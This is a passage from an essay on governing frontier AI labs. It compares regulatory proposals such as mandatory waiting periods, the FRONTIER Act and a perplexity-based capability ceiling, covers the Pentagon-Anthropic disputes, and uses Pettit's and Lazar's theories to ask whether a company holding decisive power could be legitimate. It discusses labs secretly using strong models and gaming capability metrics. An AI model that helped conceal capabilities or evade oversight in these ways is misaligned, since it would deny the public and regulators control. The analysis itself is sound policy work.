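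Only the waiting period is aimed directly at the fear that a lab could use its best model to build a growing lead over everyone else. It would delay each round of that process and give officials a fixed time to examine the new model. Ninety days is long enough to get a temporary court order, but the courts took about twice that long to decide either of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. Evaluators would need to be able to tell when a model was "much stronger" and whether a lab was secretly using it during the wait.

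Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on November 30. They want labs to agree on a ceiling for how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as nuclear licensing does. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text:

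**perplexity = exp(−average log-probability the model gave to each word that actually came next)**

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words (in practice, often parts of words), so lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is precise and takes little computation. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it as a limit would also push labs towards reinforcement learning. This method trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it much better at a task without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay under the ceiling while its models became more dangerous.

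A ceiling that labs agree on among themselves would also be a private agreement about a danger that affects everyone. Even if the government shielded the agreement from antitrust law, the companies would have written the terms, and voters would have no direct way to change them.

### How the proposals compare

| | Reach | Knowledge | Speed | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Models on the EU market; research before release largely exempt | Compulsory access, including to weights | Urgent orders possible before a formal case | Fines up to 3% of turnover; loss of the European market |
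| FRONTIER Act | Development, release and internal use, if a listed risk is imminent | Licensed verifiers inside the largest labs; incident reports | Secretary can act first; company can challenge afterwards | Up to $10 million a day; prosecution |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use, if one of three listed risks is imminent | Unlicensed evaluators, whom labs may pay | A judge must agree first | Court order |
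| Amodei's plan | Training and internal use as well as release | Outside tests; evaluators inside labs | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Government power to block training |
| Altman and Brockman's ceiling | Any model above the agreed limit | Labs measure ability and show safeguards | Safeguards come before the limit rises | Labs' agreement, unless a law adopts it |

Amodei's plan best addresses the danger of a lab growing powerful in private, but it is an outline, while the FRONTIER Act is a bill Congress could vote on. These rules could make it harder for a company to gain decisive power unnoticed, but none of them would do much against a company that already had it.

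### Who would write the rules?

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Large companies may welcome strict rules because they can afford lawyers that smaller competitors can't.

The charge has some merit. Anthropic wrote its own bill, and OpenAI published a blueprint in June that would turn several state laws into federal law and then stop states from adding more, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Both companies would gain from a single set of rules, particularly one they helped write. Letting labs choose and pay unlicensed evaluators is the sort of provision a captured regulator would accept.

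But the charge doesn't fit some of the proposals well. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI, so they wouldn't keep many start-ups out. A mandatory wait would hurt the leading lab most, because it would delay use of the strongest model. Sacks had also defended the June order against Anthropic, in which an official restricted a model without published criteria. Such an order gives a favoured company at least as much room to lobby as a statute does, and gives the public less chance to notice the lobbying.

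### Does asking for new law concede the objection?

Critics of private control could say that these proposals refute the claim that AI companies *already* answer to elected authority under existing law. The most thorough survey of that law found that it couldn't support a licensing system, and the heads of the two best-known labs are asking for rules they wouldn't need if current law were enough.

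A defender can answer that an elected legislature's main job is to change the law, and that drug companies were within the reach of elected government even before Congress required proof of safety in 1938. On this view, each new bill is evidence that the public is still in charge, and AI companies lobby Congress because they expect to have to obey the laws it passes.

The defender is right that elected government has the authority to make AI companies answer for their most dangerous work. But the original reply made the stronger claim that it already does. The difference would matter little if the danger were growing slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. "The window to get AI policy right is closing," said Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER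 Act, in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

How much of the objection survives therefore depends on whether Congress acts while companies still have to obey it. If Congress required labs to get public permission to train or use the most powerful models, a lab would hold such a model on terms that elected representatives had set and could withdraw. Until then, a lab that develops one in private is doing something Congress has neither approved nor forbidden.

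## Is being subject to law enough to make private power legitimate?

If the law worked perfectly, officials would know what every lab had built, courts would act in time, and companies would obey every order. The legitimacy objection would then be much weaker against today's AI companies, because voters could change the rules these companies work under. It would still apply to a company with decisive power, which would obey the law only as long as it chose to.

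### Power that nobody voted for

A hospital decides which patients get surgery first, a bank can refuse the loan a family needs to buy a house, and a newspaper can end a politician's career. Voters didn't choose the people who make these decisions, yet few people think these institutions' power is illegitimate. The usual explanation is that public law limits what the institutions may do, and the public can change that law.

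In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit sorts the law's protections against private power into four types, and a hospital patient has all of them. Criminal law forbids a surgeon to operate on her without her consent. She can sue over a botched operation. Medical law gives her specific rights as a patient, and some of these let her protect herself, such as the right to refuse treatment.

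Elections would make some of these institutions worse. An editor who owed the job to voters or ministers would be slower to criticise them. Even for public offices such as judgeships, Pettit prefers appointment under strict rules, because elections would tempt officials to please their supporters.

On this view, an AI company doesn't need a vote in its favour. In a free society people may do what the law doesn't forbid, and a company that builds a model within the law is using that freedom. If the public dislikes the result, Congress can forbid it.

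### Having permission

The opposing case starts from the difference between using a power properly and having a right to it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar (2022) argues that people with power over others must use it for good ends, in the right way, and with a right to use it at all. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates the last requirement with the example of Magistrate Smith, who may set someone's bail when Joe may not. Joe might choose fairer terms and follow the same procedure, but he still lacks the right because nobody gave him the job.

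In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) gives the example of the phone apps that warned people they had been near someone with COVID-19. The apps could work well on most phones only by using a system that Apple and Google had designed. The two companies chose a design that protected users' privacy but couldn't support the tracing that health workers did by hand. Lazar thinks the choice belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, and his complaint would hold even if the companies had broken no law and chosen well.

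Lazar makes the standards for legitimacy stricter as the stakes rise, especially when someone sets and enforces rules for others. This keeps the argument from condemning every business that makes an important decision. A hospital or a newspaper needs little more than ordinary legal permission, while someone who governs others needs democratic authorisation. The line between them is hard to draw, and Lazar sets it low enough to include search engines and social media. Many people who don't think Google needs a public mandate to rank websites would still think a company needs one to hold a weapon no army could resist.

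Lazar also compares public authorisation to consent, which means little if the person giving it doesn't know what they are agreeing to or can't take it back. He imagines a town that lets a computer pick 100 litter wardens in secret and keeps no record. None of them can prove they hold the job, so in his view the town has given them no authority.

The comparison weakens the claim that a company has permission to do whatever Congress hasn't forbidden. Legislators can't knowingly permit a model they have never heard of. Better reporting would help, but if officials learned about a lab's models and kept the information from voters, the public still wouldn't know what it was allowing.

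### The kindly master

Pettit's own theory is less about who authorised a power than about who could stop it. He belongs to the republican tradition, which dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. In *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), he says that one agent dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, or more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, penalising it, or misleading the person about it. The company in Amodei's example, which indoctrinates its customers, would be interfering with them even if it broke no law.

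Holding the power is enough for domination, even if no one uses it. A Roman slave with a kindly master might do as he liked all his life, but only because the master let him. Pettit also imagines a person facing several open doors and a doorkeeper who could shut any of them, so the doorkeeper controls which doors the person can use.

This theory lends considerable support to the defenders of existing law. Pettit argues that law is both necessary and sufficient to protect citizens from domination by one another. He compares it to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being present. A surgeon is physically able to harm a patient but can't do it at will, because he would go to prison for it. If the law restrains an AI company as effectively, the company doesn't dominate anyone, even though nobody elected its chief executive.

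But a company with decisive power could, by definition, resist its own government, so the law could not take away its power to interfere. If supposing that the law works perfectly means that the law could stop the company whatever the company wanted, then the company doesn't have decisive power. If it means only that the company always obeys, the public still depends on the company's choice to obey, as a slave depends on a master's kindness.

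Pettit also argues that someone who already has the power to interfere with people dominates them now, however unlikely that person is to use it. If someone might gain that power later, they don't yet dominate anyone, and how much we worry should depend on how likely they are to gain it. As of 2026, no AI company has decisive power, so on this account the danger is that one might get it. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that technology companies already dominate their users in smaller ways, because their algorithms can influence what users do and think while users have little power in return. That may be true, but ordinary legislation could still fix it.

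In Pettit's theory, a lab could dominate people with a secret model, since people can live under someone's power without knowing it. However, Pettit thinks the dominating party has to know what it is able to do. A lab that had built an irresistible system wouldn't dominate anyone until it discovered what the system could do.

Critics think Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that any group of people could join forces against an individual, so everyone is always dominated. Pettit replies that a group that might form isn't yet an agent with a will. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Thomas Simpson argues that a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any single citizen. Pettit answers that only complaints against the government could win such general support.

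Simpson's objection is harder to answer, because majorities have often united against unpopular individuals. But neither objection does much to defend a company with decisive power, which would be a single organisation with a chief executive and a working weapon. Lazar also rejects Pettit's standard and asks instead how *likely* wrongful interference is, but he still thinks that unauthorised power undermines equality and self-government. So the case against private decisive power doesn't depend on Pettit's theory of freedom.

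### A law-abiding private army

A businesswoman who owns an army might obey every law, admit inspectors and never threaten anyone. Whether her army is acceptable would still depend on its strength and on what the public has agreed to.

| The army | Could the government disband it against her will? | Has the public authorised it? | Is her power legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 guards, licensed under a general law | Easily | Yes | Yes |
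| 20,000 soldiers, legal only because no law forbids them | Yes, at a high cost | No | Disputed |
| Stronger than the national forces | No | No | No |
| Equally strong, approved once in a referendum | No | Yes, but it can't withdraw its approval | No |

A defender of existing law would say that the legislature can ban a private army of 20,000 soldiers whenever it likes and has chosen not to. A critic would say that nobody should assemble such a force without asking first. The critic is more persuasive here because, unlike a newspaper that gains readers, an army that keeps recruiting while the legislature debates may become too strong to ban.

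Once a private army is stronger than the state's, its owner's perfect obedience to the law no longer reassures anyone. Even if the legislature ordered her to disband it and she did, legislators would have known that the order would work only if she agreed. Next time they might write a milder law to avoid provoking her, and she would have influenced legislation without breaking a law or saying anything. Pettit suggests asking whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A senator voting on the army's future could not look its owner in the eye in this way, because the senator would have good reason to fear her.

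The referendum shows that a single vote isn't enough either. Lazar requires permission that the public can withdraw, and Pettit requires continuing control, so both would reject an army that voters approved once and could never dismiss. The same reasoning applies to a president who commanded an obedient AI force that no court or Congress could restrain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Roman republicans called domination by private parties *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. Transferring a company's model to the government could replace *dominium* with *imperium*.

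Unlike this army, an AI company has models that can also do medical research and write software, so the public would lose far more from a ban than from disbanding some soldiers. But the company's power could also be harder to detect and resist, because it can keep a model on its own servers and may need few people to run it, whereas soldiers are visible and can refuse orders.

### A statute, a letter and a threat

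Congress, the president and the officials beneath them act in different ways, and some of these ways give the public much more control than others. The claim that companies answer to elected authority leaves out these differences.

A statute is public and normally applies to every company in the same position, and a later Congress can repeal it. An official's letter relies on power delegated by Congress and can single out one company without a hearing, as Lutnick's June export letter to Anthropic did. A threat made in negotiation might rest on no legal power, and if the company gives in, a court has nothing to review.

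In *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) accept the principle behind Hegseth's February ultimatum to Anthropic, that the military should answer for its conduct to Congress, the courts and the chain of command rather than to its suppliers. But they point out that an ultimatum is neither an act of Congress nor a rule the public can comment on.

They also report that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the same day the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Sam Altman said the agreement preserved the same two principles, on domestic mass surveillance and on human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI relied on technical safeguards and its own staff, while Anthropic had wanted contractual prohibitions. Still, with a statute, both companies would have known in advance which protections were acceptable.

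Under Pettit's test for public decisions, the losers should have reason to see their loss as tough luck under a fair system, not the work of a hostile will. A company that loses a vote in Congress can usually see its loss that way. Anthropic had less reason to after the June letter, because Lutnick published no criteria and reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. The Cairo Review describes officials, labs and cloud companies as improvising the decision, and says it remained unclear who had the authority to decide whether a model could be released.

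Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended this kind of pressure in October. He had recently become a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, where he was responsible for the government's relationship with the labs. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that when an interviewer asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to manage that relationship, Michael said they were. He cited past limits on exporting encryption and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* presents his remarks as a promise to use such tools on companies that don't cooperate with the government.

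Michael cited the June order as proof that the government would act. He repeated the administration's account that Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model, and said export controls followed within two hours.

He may have meant only that the government would use export controls against a dangerous model, which is what export law is for. His example involved a model that officials considered dangerous, and he told the interviewers that the president would act with urgency "should there ever be a real issue". But he may also have meant that the government could use export controls against a lab that refused to cooperate. Companies have no general legal duty to cooperate with the government, and using export controls on a lab that declined to join Trump's voluntary testing scheme would make the scheme compulsory.

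Michael isn't elected either, but he gets his authority from a president whom voters chose, which gives him a connection to the public that no chief executive has. In Bovens's view of accountability, officials must in turn answer to those who gave them their power. Voters and Congress can hold Michael to account for a published order much more easily than for something he says to a company in private. So a company that does whatever officials ask may answer to them more than to the public.

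### When a company beats the government in court

Judge Lin's August ruling against Hegseth's designation can be read as an escape from public control. An elected president and his defence secretary had made a decision about national security, and a wealthy company persuaded an unelected judge to overturn it. If AI companies can do this whenever they dislike an order, they answer to elected government only when they want to.

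The other reading is better supported. Lin held the executive to the Constitution and to a statute Congress had passed, and she left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. Pettit counts the ability to challenge officials in court among the ways a people controls its government, and a company's lawsuit can serve that purpose even when the company sues for selfish reasons. The steel companies that defeated President Truman in court in 1952 were as subject to the law afterward as before.

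One way to tell whether a company that wins in court has escaped accountability is to ask what the public could still do about it. Congress could amend the supply chain statute to cover American companies whose contract terms worry the Pentagon, and Anthropic would have to comply. Part of the ruling would still stand, because Lin also found that Hegseth had punished the company for its speech, and Congress can't repeal the First Amendment by ordinary legislation. But the First Amendment protects everyone who criticises the government, including people who criticise AI companies.

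The D.C. Circuit's September ruling for the Pentagon is equally mixed evidence. It shows that a leading lab can lose to the government in court, and Anthropic responded by asking for a rehearing rather than defying the judges. But if Judge Henderson was right that the majority stretched the statute, the ruling gave an official more discretion than Congress intended, which strengthened the executive but not elected authority as a whole.

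A company would escape public control if it won because officials feared it or couldn't do without it. Neither ruling involved that. Both concerned the limits of the government's power over a supplier, not whether a private company may hold decisive power.

### Companies that help to write the law

The case for accepting private power depends on the public's ability to change the law, and AI companies are trying to influence how it changes. Voters learned of Anthropic's draft bill only when Politico published it, although OpenAI released its blueprint openly. Corporations can't vote or donate directly to federal candidates, but since *Citizens United* (2010) they have been able to spend without limit on independent political advertising.

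Some of this influence is useful, because legislators need to hear from people who understand the technology. Companies also have the same right as other groups to argue for the rules they prefer, and Congress can ignore them. A law isn't illegitimate just because a company suggested some of its wording.

How serious the problem is depends on what political equality requires. Kolodny proposes that, in formal voting procedures, two people have equal influence if their votes would be equally likely to decide the outcome, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Lobbying doesn't affect equality by that measure, since a chief executive still has one vote. But Pettit observes that a society with widespread gerrymandering could pass this test, and Kolodny himself accepts that it is undemanding. Pettit wants citizens to have an equal share of control over government, and a company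 with regular access to the people writing a bill has much more than that.

AI companies also have an advantage that banks and oil companies usually lack, because officials depend on them to explain what unreleased models can do. The companies can therefore influence both a proposed law and the facts legislators use to judge it. Independent testing would reduce this advantage more directly than a limit on political spending. Without such testing, the public can still change the law, but it has less power to do so than the comparison with hospitals and newspapers suggests.

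### People with no vote

Most people who use American AI models, and most people whom a company with decisive power could dominate, live outside the United States. They can't vote for Congress or the president. Even perfect American law would give them no control over these companies, only the protections American voters chose to give them.

The June export order is a small example. It targeted foreign customers, but only American customers had representatives in Congress who could demand an explanation from Lutnick.

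If a power is legitimate only when the people subject to it have authorised it, American voters can't authorise either a company or their own government to dominate Brazilians. Someone who objects to private decisive power because the public didn't choose it therefore has to explain why Pentagon control of the same model would be acceptable to people in other countries. American democracy can make the Pentagon answerable to Americans for how it uses the model, which is valuable, but the model could still threaten other countries.

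Closer government control could make matters worse abroad. The Cairo Review warns that if the United States treats advanced AI only as an advantage to keep from China, Beijing will see every tie between a lab and the government as evidence of containment. It also expects Washington's interventions to make openly released models more attractive, particularly Chinese ones, because American officials' decisions have less effect on users who run their own copies.

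Pettit believes each people should be free from domination by other peoples and multinational bodies, which would require an international order strong enough to protect them. The nearest proposal for AI came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. According to The Cairo Review, he suggested an American-led system of global governance that might include China, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For now, people outside the United States depend on what their own governments can do, and even the European Union's powers would not stop an American lab from using a model at home.
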